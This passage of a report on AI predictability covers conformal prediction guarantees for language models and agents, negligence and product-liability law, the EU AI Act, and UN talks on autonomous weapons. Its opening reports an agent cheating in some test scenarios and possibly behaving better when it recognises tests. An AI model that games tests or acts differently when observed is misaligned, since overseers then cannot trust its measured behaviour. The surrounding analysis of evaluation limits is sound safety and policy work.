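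GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate is an average across 25 scenarios, so a company cannot assume the same rate on its own tasks. The agent could have cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would have a serious problem, while most others would have none. The rate in ordinary work could also be lower if the scenarios offered unusual incentives to cheat, or higher if the agent behaved better because it recognised the tests.

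Running the same scenarios more times would make the average more precise but would not show what happens in new ones. If an agent never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, however often the testers ran them, it could still cheat in up to 11% of all possible scenarios by the clean-run formula with *n* = 25, even if the 25 were a random sample. A company that wants an upper limit on the cheating rate in its own work would do better to test the agent on a random sample of the company's real tasks. If careful checks found no cheating in 299 of them, the company could claim a rate below 1% for tasks of that kind.

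## Can a system's answers carry a guaranteed error rate?

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed in the late 1990s, lets the user choose a system's error rate, whereas an ordinary test only measures it. The system gives as many answers to each question as it needs to keep to the chosen rate, and an error means that none of those answers is acceptable. The result is a *coverage guarantee*, a proved lower bound on how often the set of answers will contain an acceptable one.

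### From ranked scores to a guarantee

Suppose a model sorts complaints among five departments and gives each department a probability. A company wants the model's suggestions to miss the right department no more than 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect calibration cases, which are complaints that the model did not see in training and whose right department the company already knows. Here there are 99.
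2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right department. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here *n* is the number of calibration cases and α is the chosen error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
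4. For a new complaint, score every department in the same way, and return all those with scores no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the model suggests every department it gives a probability of at least 15%. A complaint with 96% for one department gets one suggestion, a complaint with 55% and 30% for two departments gets two, and a complaint with 20% for each of the five departments gets all five.

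The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The new complaint's right department has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new complaint comes from the same source as the old ones, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. If it is, it can't exceed the threshold, so the right department is in the set. Ties between scores can only raise the chance that the right department is included.

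The guarantee doesn't require anyone to foresee the model's answers. Before the next complaint arrives, the company doesn't know which departments the model will suggest, but it knows that the chance of the right one being left out is at most 10%. ISO had this kind of assurance in mind when it suggested, in drafting its definition, that a statistical guarantee may be more useful than foresight.

The proof also doesn't require the model to be accurate. If its probabilities were random, the threshold would rise until the sets were large enough to contain the right department 90% of the time by chance. A system that always suggested all five departments would never leave out the right one, but it would be useless for choosing between them.

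The 90% is an average over all the sets of calibration cases the company might have collected. Any one set of 99 gives a fixed threshold, whose true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keep coverage between 88% and 92%. The number of cases also limits the error rate a user can ask for, since with *n* cases the method can't certify a rate below 1/(*n* + 1). The lowest rate it can certify with 99 cases is 1%, and a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999.

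### Right on average, wrong for a group

A 90% guarantee can hold even if the system fails everyone in some group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%.

The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which gives each its own threshold and guarantee. This requires more labelled cases. A company that wants a 1% error rate in each of 20 groups needs at least 99 cases per group, or 1,980 in all. It must also know in advance which groups matter and be able to tell which group a new case belongs to.

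Without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for groups of cases cannot be extended to every single case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) sets out the known result for numerical predictions, which is that a method that guaranteed coverage for every individual input would have to give ranges of infinite average width. The calibration data will usually contain no other case exactly like the new one, so a patient can have a guarantee for patients of a certain age with a certain condition, but not one for themselves alone. Methods that adjust the threshold to the difficulty of each question can partly make up for this. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models, keeping the average guarantee and making coverage more even across different prompts.

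### When new cases differ from the old ones

The equal chance of each rank depends on the new case being *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. Distribution shift violates it and also invalidates the limits from ordinary testing.

Suppose a hospital calibrates a system on scans, half from infants and half from adults, and the system's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the infants and 85% of the adults. Overall coverage is 90%. If only 5% of the patients are infants when the hospital puts the system into use, coverage falls to 85.5%.

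The hospital can correct for this by weighting each calibration case by its group's share of current patients divided by that group's share of the calibration cases, here 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults. This restores the guarantee if the hospital knows the new mix of patients and scans of a given kind still lead to the same diagnoses. But 1,000 weighted cases provide only about as much information as 550 unweighted ones. For gradual changes of unknown size, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving more weight to recent cases. This often works in practice, but the loss of coverage depends on how far the data have drifted, which nobody can measure exactly.

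### From five departments to free text

A language model has too many possible answers to score one by one. Even for the next token, a set that reaches the required coverage can include many unlikely candidates. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) makes these sets smaller by first ruling out part of the vocabulary. For whole answers, researchers usually sample a few candidates from the model and apply conformal prediction to those.

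Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses nothing but the answers, so the method works on commercial models whose internal probabilities users can't see:

1. Ask the system the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0".
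3. Rank the groups by size, with the most common answer first.
4. For each calibration question, record the rank of the first acceptable answer. This rank is the score.
5. Find the threshold as before. If it is 2, the system returns the two most common answers to each new question.

Sometimes none of the ten answers is acceptable, so Mouzouni adds the option "none of these" after the last answer in the ranking. If seven answers are B and three are C, a threshold of 2 gives a set containing B and C, and a threshold of 3 adds "none of these". The method guarantees that, with at least the chosen probability, the set contains an acceptable answer or includes "none of these", which indicates that the system may not have produced one.

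The method also gives each system a *reliability level* for each task:

Reliability level = (calibration questions whose most common answer is acceptable) / (*n* + 1)

Mouzouni tested five models on up to five public sets of questions. The table gives each reliability level, with a 95% lower limit in brackets. For example, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 474 of 500 calibration questions in grade-school mathematics, so its reliability level is 474/501, or 94.6%.

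| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.6% (92.9%) | 96.0% (94.5%) | 89.8% (87.5%) | 95.4% (93.8%) | 93.8% (91.9%) |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 83.4% (80.6%) | 81.6% (78.7%) | 66.5% (63.0%) | 66.7% (63.2%) | 77.8% (74.7%) |
| Open questions (TruthfulQA) | 96.8% (95.3%) | – | – | 85.3% (82.4%) | 84.8% (81.8%) |
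| Film choices (BigBench) | 75.4% (68.9%) | – | – | – | – |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69.9% (61.4%) | – | – | – | – |

The reliability level is an estimate of how accurate the most common answer is. Mouzouni acknowledges that it is not a lower limit, and that an estimate from a single calibration set is too high nearly half the time. The limits in brackets come from the same kind of calculation as the upper limits on failure rates in ordinary testing. A company that wants one answer per question therefore learns little more from the reliability level than from an ordinary test of the most common answer.

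Conformal prediction adds sets of answers, which were informative only on the easier tasks. With an error rate of 10%, GPT-4.1 needed a threshold of 1 in school mathematics and on the open questions, where its single most common answer was acceptable 95.6% and 97.6% of the time. On the other three tasks the threshold was 2, and the sets contained an acceptable answer for only 83.8% of the academic questions, 79.2% of the film questions and 70.7% of the programming problems. The guarantee still held because the "none of these" warning covered enough of the remaining questions. But the warning appeared on 72% to 90% of the questions in these tasks and gives the user very little information, because at a threshold of 2 it appears whenever all ten answers agree, even if they are right.

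Better calibration could not have fixed the programming result, because on 26.8% of the problems GPT-4.1 failed all 20 times Mouzouni sampled it. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by offering a guarantee only for error rates above a minimum, which depends on how often sampling produces no acceptable answer.

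### Who decides what is acceptable?

Every calibration case needs a judgement of which answers are acceptable, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those judgements. For the programming problems, unit tests provided these judgements by running the code and checking the results. For the open questions, Mouzouni used GPT-4.1 as the judge, without giving it reference answers. GPT-4.1's level of 96.8% is therefore based on its approval of its own answers.

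That approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. On tasks with known right answers, GPT-4.1 as a judge approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers, depending on the task and on which model had written them. Of its own first attempts at the programming problems, it approved 91.5%, but only 64.6% passed the tests. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* similarly describes labelling correct answers as a bottleneck for open-ended text.

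The remedy is for people or automatic tests to supply the labels. Mouzouni estimates that a few hundred labelled questions from the company's field are enough to recalibrate. Labelling is likely to be the main expense, since sampling GPT-4.1 ten times per question on all five tasks cost at most $84.

### Errors that come in degrees

A set of answers either contains an acceptable one or doesn't, but many errors are matters of degree. A program that outlines a tumour may miss 2% of it or 60%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to the average size of such a loss. The system has a setting λ that makes it more cautious, for example by marking more of the image as possible tumour. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

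(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *L*ᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case *i*, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The formula counts the new case as having this largest loss. With 99 cases, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the calibration losses may add up to no more than 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows nine misses among the 99, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

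Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on images of growths in the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. They set a 10% limit on the missed share of each growth, and the average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the images was 9.87%. The method can also limit a measure of harm. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) does this for language models without looking inside them.

The proof requires that more caution never increases the loss. If more caution can increase it, the average loss may exceed the limit by almost any amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can make the system far too cautious. Two other papers weaken the requirement instead. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) needs many calibration cases relative to the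 number of settings considered, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) needs a procedure whose choice of setting is stable when the data change slightly.

### Guarantees for agents

For an agent, the quantity to limit may be the rate of harmful actions. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a separate model estimates the action's risk. If the estimate is below the calibrated threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, another model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider, or abort. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks of their own and on existing tests. They report that the method met its risk limit and balanced safety, helpfulness and interruptions better than the alternatives.

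They say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees less, because it counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent *proposes*. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, the safeguard allows 200, and 10 of those are harmful. The system meets its 1% limit, although 5% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

Like average accuracy, an error rate averaged over actions can hide the most damaging errors. If email recipients make up 2% of the fields an agent fills in, the agent could get every recipient wrong and still meet a 5% limit on errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each kind of field its own threshold and limit, but pools the rarest kinds because they provide too few calibration cases. In tests with six language models, this method kept to the separate limits more consistently than the other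 methods.

The steps of a task are also not exchangeable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, and that whether a step was correct may depend on how the task ends. Blocking an action also changes what happens next, so runs recorded without a safeguard may not resemble runs with one.

Valid guarantees for each step give only a weak guarantee for the whole task. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of being covered, all ten will be covered in only 35% of tasks. A developer can reach 90% for the whole task by requiring 99% at each step, even if the steps are not independent, but the sets of answers will be larger. A tester can instead treat each complete run as one case. Runs on randomly chosen tasks are exchangeable, but someone has to label a complete run for every calibration case.

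*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can measure this error rate while the agent is working, because the right answers are not available then. A supervisor needs a visible signal, such as an alert whenever a step's set doesn't contain exactly one answer. The rate of these alerts generally differs from the error rate.

### Answering only when the error is low enough

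Many users want one answer or none, so a system can *abstain* when its estimated uncertainty is above a threshold. A threshold can look good on an accuracy-rejection curve by luck, so the user needs an upper limit on the error rate among the answers the system will give.

Conformal risk control doesn't directly guarantee an error rate among the questions a system answers, because a stricter threshold for answering can remove right answers and leave wrong ones, which may raise the rate. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold, starting with a strict threshold and loosening it until the limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 5%. At a strict threshold, the system answers 100 calibration questions and gets one wrong. The 95% upper limit is 4.7%, so the threshold passes. At a looser threshold, it answers 200 and gets six wrong. The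 measured error rate is 3%, but the upper limit is 5.8%, so the tester stops and keeps the stricter threshold.

A very strict threshold makes the error rate hard to estimate because it leaves few answered cases. With 500 answered cases, a bound in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) guarantees that the chance of the measured error rate being off by more than 10 percentage points is below 0.01%. With 50, it guarantees only that the chance is below 74%.

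In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested a similar method on seven language models. They measured uncertainty by asking each question ten times and checking how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows results for three of the models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, averaged over random splits of the data into calibration and test questions.

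| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | answers 66%, 4.4% wrong | answers 87%, 9.2% wrong | answers 100%, 16.8% wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | answers 39%, 4.1% wrong | answers 61%, 9.0% wrong | answers 87%, 19.0% wrong |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | usually no threshold passes | answers 13%, 7.1% wrong | answers 65%, 18.5% wrong |

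For Qwen2.5-14B, abstaining on a third of the questions cuts the error rate from 16.8% to 4.4%. The target was too strict for Vicuna-13B, and no threshold passed in 86 of 100 divisions of the data. In the other 14, the model answered about 4% of the questions and got 5.5% of those wrong, which is over the target. The method limits how often a threshold that doesn't meet the target will pass, but when hardly any threshold meets it, most of those that pass may have done so by chance.

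Trying many thresholds also makes it more likely that one will appear to meet the target error rate by chance. Dong and Shinnou's proof corrects for this by requiring a stricter confidence limit at each threshold. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each limit must hold with 99.5% confidence. Their experiments leave out this correction, and their published procedure, unlike Angelopoulos and Bates's, doesn't stop at the first failure. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to the figures in the table, although the error rates were below the target in nearly all of their tests.

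The limit on errors among answered questions is again an average and requires exchangeable cases. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) removes the need for exchangeability by adjusting the abstention rule as the system is used. Its method is designed to control the error rate over a whole period, even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing how the system handled the earlier ones. But the method requires feedback on the system's answers throughout that period, so it suits a service whose users soon find out whether an answer was right.

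## Which kind of predictability do law and standards require?

Lawmakers have mostly not chosen between the two definitions. Negligence law depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, but courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a developer can often foresee that from test records. The European Union's AI Act has one article on human oversight and another on measured accuracy. Draft rules on autonomous weapons would require that people be able to anticipate the effects of an attack and that the weapon be adequately predictable.

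### Foreseeability in negligence

A person who carelessly injures someone may have to pay compensation under the law of negligence. *Foreseeability* limits this liability to harm that a reasonable person in the same position could have expected, so a defendant who failed to think about such harm can still be liable. *The Foreseeability Paradox* quotes a 1931 treatise by the legal scholar Fowler Harper, who based the standard on "general experience" of what certain activities lead to, rather than the experience of particular individuals.

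General experience is a rough kind of statistics, and courts have sometimes used actual counts. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of an English ground and hit a woman on the road. Batsmen had hit balls that far about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could foresee such an accident, but held that the chance was too small to make the club negligent.

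Contract law uses foreseeability too. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) takes the UN convention on international sales of goods as a model of widely accepted contract principles. Under the convention, a seller who breaks a contract is liable even if not at fault, but only for losses the seller foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, when making the contract.

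### Does learned behaviour escape liability?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that some machine-learning systems don't meet the legal requirement of foreseeability. If neither the system's conduct nor the resulting harm was foreseeable, a victim may have nobody to sue. They cite the legal scholar Curtis Karnow, who doubts that American law can deal with truly autonomous robots. Such a robot interacts with a complicated environment, so its actions and the harm they cause may be unforeseeable. Karnow also points out that *strict liability*, which applies without fault, doesn't fully solve the problem because foreseeability limits it too.

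The usual reply is that the law requires foresight of a type of harm, not of the particular events that led to it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, its paraffin vapour exploded, and an eight-year-old boy was severely burned. Nobody could have been expected to foresee the explosion. The House of Lords still held the workers' employer liable, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned.

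This reply covers a large share of AI accidents. A carmaker can foresee that one of its cars may hit a pedestrian, even though it can't foresee that the car will misread a particular shadow on a particular evening. Under the definitions used so far, the court needs a forecast of a coarse outcome, not of the output.

However, the result depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted over a worker. The employer could have foreseen burns from a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim. A court would face the same choice between a broad and a narrow description with the false tip that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip was foreseeable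 only under a broad description, so a developer's lawyer will argue for a narrow one.

Some cases will still involve a kind of harm that really is new. Erdélyi and Erdélyi reject strict liability as a solution because, they argue, it avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it and could discourage innovation. They propose a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, that would quickly compensate people whose lawsuits are hopeless, uncertain or too expensive. The fund would make foreseeability matter less to victims, but it would also give developers less reason to look for failures in advance, unless riskier developers had to pay more into it.

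The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. A company can't rely on this defence just because its own staff didn't foresee the defect, and the same is true under the test that Zhou and colleagues propose.

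### Foreseeability as a calculation

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose that researchers compute foreseeability for automated vehicles from the "BPL" formula. The American judge Learned Hand stated this formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

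Suppose a better sensor costs $300 per car. Without it, each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian during its working life, and a court values that loss at $5 million. *P* × *L* is then $500, more than the sensor's cost, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, *P* × *L* would be $250, and the company could leave the sensor out without being negligent.

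*P* is a rate, so using this formula doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular accident. It turns a rule about human foresight into a statistical criterion. Engineers could apply it before selling a car, and a court could check their arithmetic afterwards.

*P* is hard to estimate. Kraus and colleagues criticise existing data-driven methods for being rigid, ignoring uncertainty and depending on simulated data. The sensor example shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose the company has simulated 10,000 car lifetimes without a death. If it takes *P* to be zero, no precaution is worth paying for. But with no deaths in 10,000 lifetimes, the 95% upper limit on *P* is about 3 in 10,000, which makes *P* × *L* as high as $1,500, five times the price of the sensor. The formula doesn't determine which of these figures a careful company should use.

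The formula also combines foreseeability and negligence, which courts often treat as separate questions. The cricket club could foresee the accident but was not negligent, because the accident was so unlikely. Comparing *B* with *P* × *L* determines whether someone was negligent, but it doesn't set a value of *P* below which an accident counts as unforeseeable. *P* also depends on how the accident is described, as foreseeability does. The chance of hitting any pedestrian is much higher than the chance of hitting one who is pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Kraus and colleagues present their idea as a set of open research problems, so courts don't yet have a method they could use.

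### Making developers prove that they looked

*The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that the developers who could find out how a system might cause harm have little reason to, since knowing about a danger can make them liable for it. A common defence is that the person using the system should have prevented the accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. In August 2025 the jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla.

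The paper proposes that courts begin with two presumptions. One is that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and less predictable. The other is that people should not use AI where its decisions have a significant possibility of harming someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence such as:

- a published analysis of the full range of the model's behaviour;
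- tests by independent third parties on a representative sample of actual uses;
- data and code that others can use to check the results;
- a review process for any new use of a model that has already passed.

When deciding whether an AI system's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable, a court would also consider whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in that use and whether a human could override the system.

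The presumptions are about human anticipation, but nearly all the evidence that could rebut them is statistical. This would give developers a reason to test, since a company that didn't look for failures could no longer benefit from its ignorance. Requiring a representative sample of actual uses may be too strict for a new product, because nobody has used it yet. The developer can only estimate how people will use it and correct the estimate after release, which is why the review of new uses matters so much. The second presumption is also very broad, since it would cover self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, including systems that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

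### The EU AI Act

Liability law mostly applies after someone is harmed, whereas the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements that makers of "high-risk" systems must meet before selling them. High-risk systems include those for selecting job applicants, assessing credit and diagnosing disease. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Each article implies a definition of predictability, though neither uses the word "predictable".

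Article 14 leans towards requiring human anticipation. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice "unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly, and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output, and an average error rate is not enough to make that decision.

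Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to foresee the output. A recruiter can let the system rank the applicants, read the ranking and then reject it. Experiments have found that people are only slightly better than chance at judging an answer already given. The article requires the maker to enable oversight and warns of people's tendency to trust machines too much, but it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

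Article 15 relies on statistical criteria. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the maker must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Article 9, on risk management, requires makers to test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

A system can meet Article 15 without helping anyone meet Article 14. If a diagnostic system is right 97% of the time and its errors follow no pattern, the maker can state that figure in the instructions, but the doctor still can't tell which diagnoses to check. Article 13 partly addresses this problem by requiring the instructions to also describe the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, such as blurred images. A doctor can use that information to work out an operating region.

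The Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in *harmonised standards*, and the law presumes that a company that follows such a standard complies with the requirements it covers. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date when these articles would start to apply to most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready. Without a standard, a maker and a regulator have no agreed way to settle a disagreement about whether 97% accuracy is appropriate.

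### Three meanings of predictability in a weapon

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. For weapons, the most useful analysis of predictability is a 2020 study by Arthur Holland Michel, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. It separates three things that people mean by the word:

- whether a system performs as well in use as it did in testing;
- whether people can anticipate its individual actions;
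- whether people can anticipate the effects of using it.

Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy radar stations in a desert. The drone may find them as reliably as it did in tests, and its commander may be nearly certain that it will destroy only radar stations, even though nobody can say what route it will fly. The drone is then predictable in the first and third senses but not in the second.

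The first sense is a statistical criterion, and the other two are forms of anticipation. The study called for standard metrics, which would let states specify how predictable a weapon must be and check whether it is. States have since negotiated over the word without agreeing on how to measure predictability.

### Effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited"

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting elements of possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, would prohibit using such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as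 the law of armed conflict requires "in the circumstances of their use".

This is UNIDIR's third sense. The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, so its route and timing may remain unknown as long as the damage is known in advance. It also applies to one attack in particular circumstances, so a good average over many attacks would not satisfy it. Another paragraph requires "those responsible for their use" to anticipate the effects.

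The draft also lists ways to make the effects easier to anticipate. Commanders can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that the weapon may carry out by itself, which in effect sets an operating region. States should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This helps keep the weapon in use the same as the one that passed the tests.

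The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would narrow the region further by restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while an army briefly uses it to carry soldiers. If the bus has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon finds it, the commander's forecast is no longer correct. A warship is much less likely to change in this way. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it doubts that they could avoid attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

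### The dispute over "predictable" and "reliable"

The December draft said that states should understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through measures such as testing and training, but did not make this an obligation. It did not separately say that the weapon should be predictable or reliable. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at a January consultation objected that the chair had left out previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

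The words were soon restored. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the chair issued a revised text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July. The ICRC's paper shows that the July draft kept the prohibition on effects that people can't anticipate and limit. The draft also required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and added traceability and explainability. The ICRC considers that the two provisions together implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

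In the last week of talks, states argued over how predictable a weapon would have to be. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meetings, records Singapore noting that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, still had questions about the standard. Singapore, France and Australia favoured adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". Australia's main concern was that a weapon be predictable enough to inform human judgement. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning.

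A qualifier such as "adequately" makes a predictability requirement more realistic, since no weapon is perfectly predictable. It also lets each state decide what is adequate. One army could accept a weapon that picks the wrong target once in a thousand attacks, another could accept one that does so once in twenty, and both could claim to comply.

A representative of Nottingham University proposed definitions of reliability and predictability, according to the United Nations transcript of the following day. Reliability would mean the probability that the weapon functions correctly, which is a statistical criterion. Predictability would mean "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. Like the ISO/IEC definition, this does not specify who does the anticipating. It also covers both outputs and performance, so it would be hard to classify a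 weapon whose effects are certain but whose route is uncertain.

The draft discussed that day still included predictability, reliability and traceability, but no longer explainability. Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted its removal. The United States repeated its technical concerns about the prohibition, and Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used".

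The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that it read the "must" provisions, including the one on anticipating effects, as restating each state's existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. On that reading, the report adds no new test of predictability. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and held that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

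The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without settling this. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

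### What a test certificate can't tell a commander

The case for human foresight is strongest for weapons that can be acceptable in some places but not in others. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks 95% of the tanks it encounters and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. A commander could send it to a desert, where it would encounter few civilian vehicles, or to a motorway, where it would encounter many.

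| Place | Tanks there | Civilian vehicles there | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 40 | 10 | 38 | 0.1 |
| Motorway | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 10 |

In the desert, the weapon would on average attack one civilian vehicle for every 380 tanks. On the motorway, about five of every six vehicles it attacked would be civilian. Its error rates are the same in both places, so a certificate based on them would also be the same. Only someone who knows what is on the road that day can foresee the difference. Limiting the weapon to a single attack would reduce the damage on the motorway, but that attack would probably still hit civilians.

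The law of armed conflict also places its duties on people. The December draft repeats that these duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Testing the weapon can't measure that advantage, because it depends on the battle.

But the commander couldn't have made this forecast without the 95% and the 1%. Those figures have to come from tests, and specialists have to judge them long before the attack. Two inspectors with the same test records can calculate the same error rate, and a ministry can compare two weapons before buying either. Statistical evidence also has advantages in court, because test records from before the attack don't change with hindsight. A commander's expectation goes unrecorded unless somebody writes it down, and people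 tend to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once they know that it happened.

These advantages are smaller for weapons than for cars or medical devices, because armies keep their test results secret. The December draft only encourages states to share how they review the legality of weapons, and allows for national security and commercial confidentiality. Türkiye added that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A court or a foreign government might therefore never see the evidence behind a claim that only 1% of civilian vehicles are at risk.
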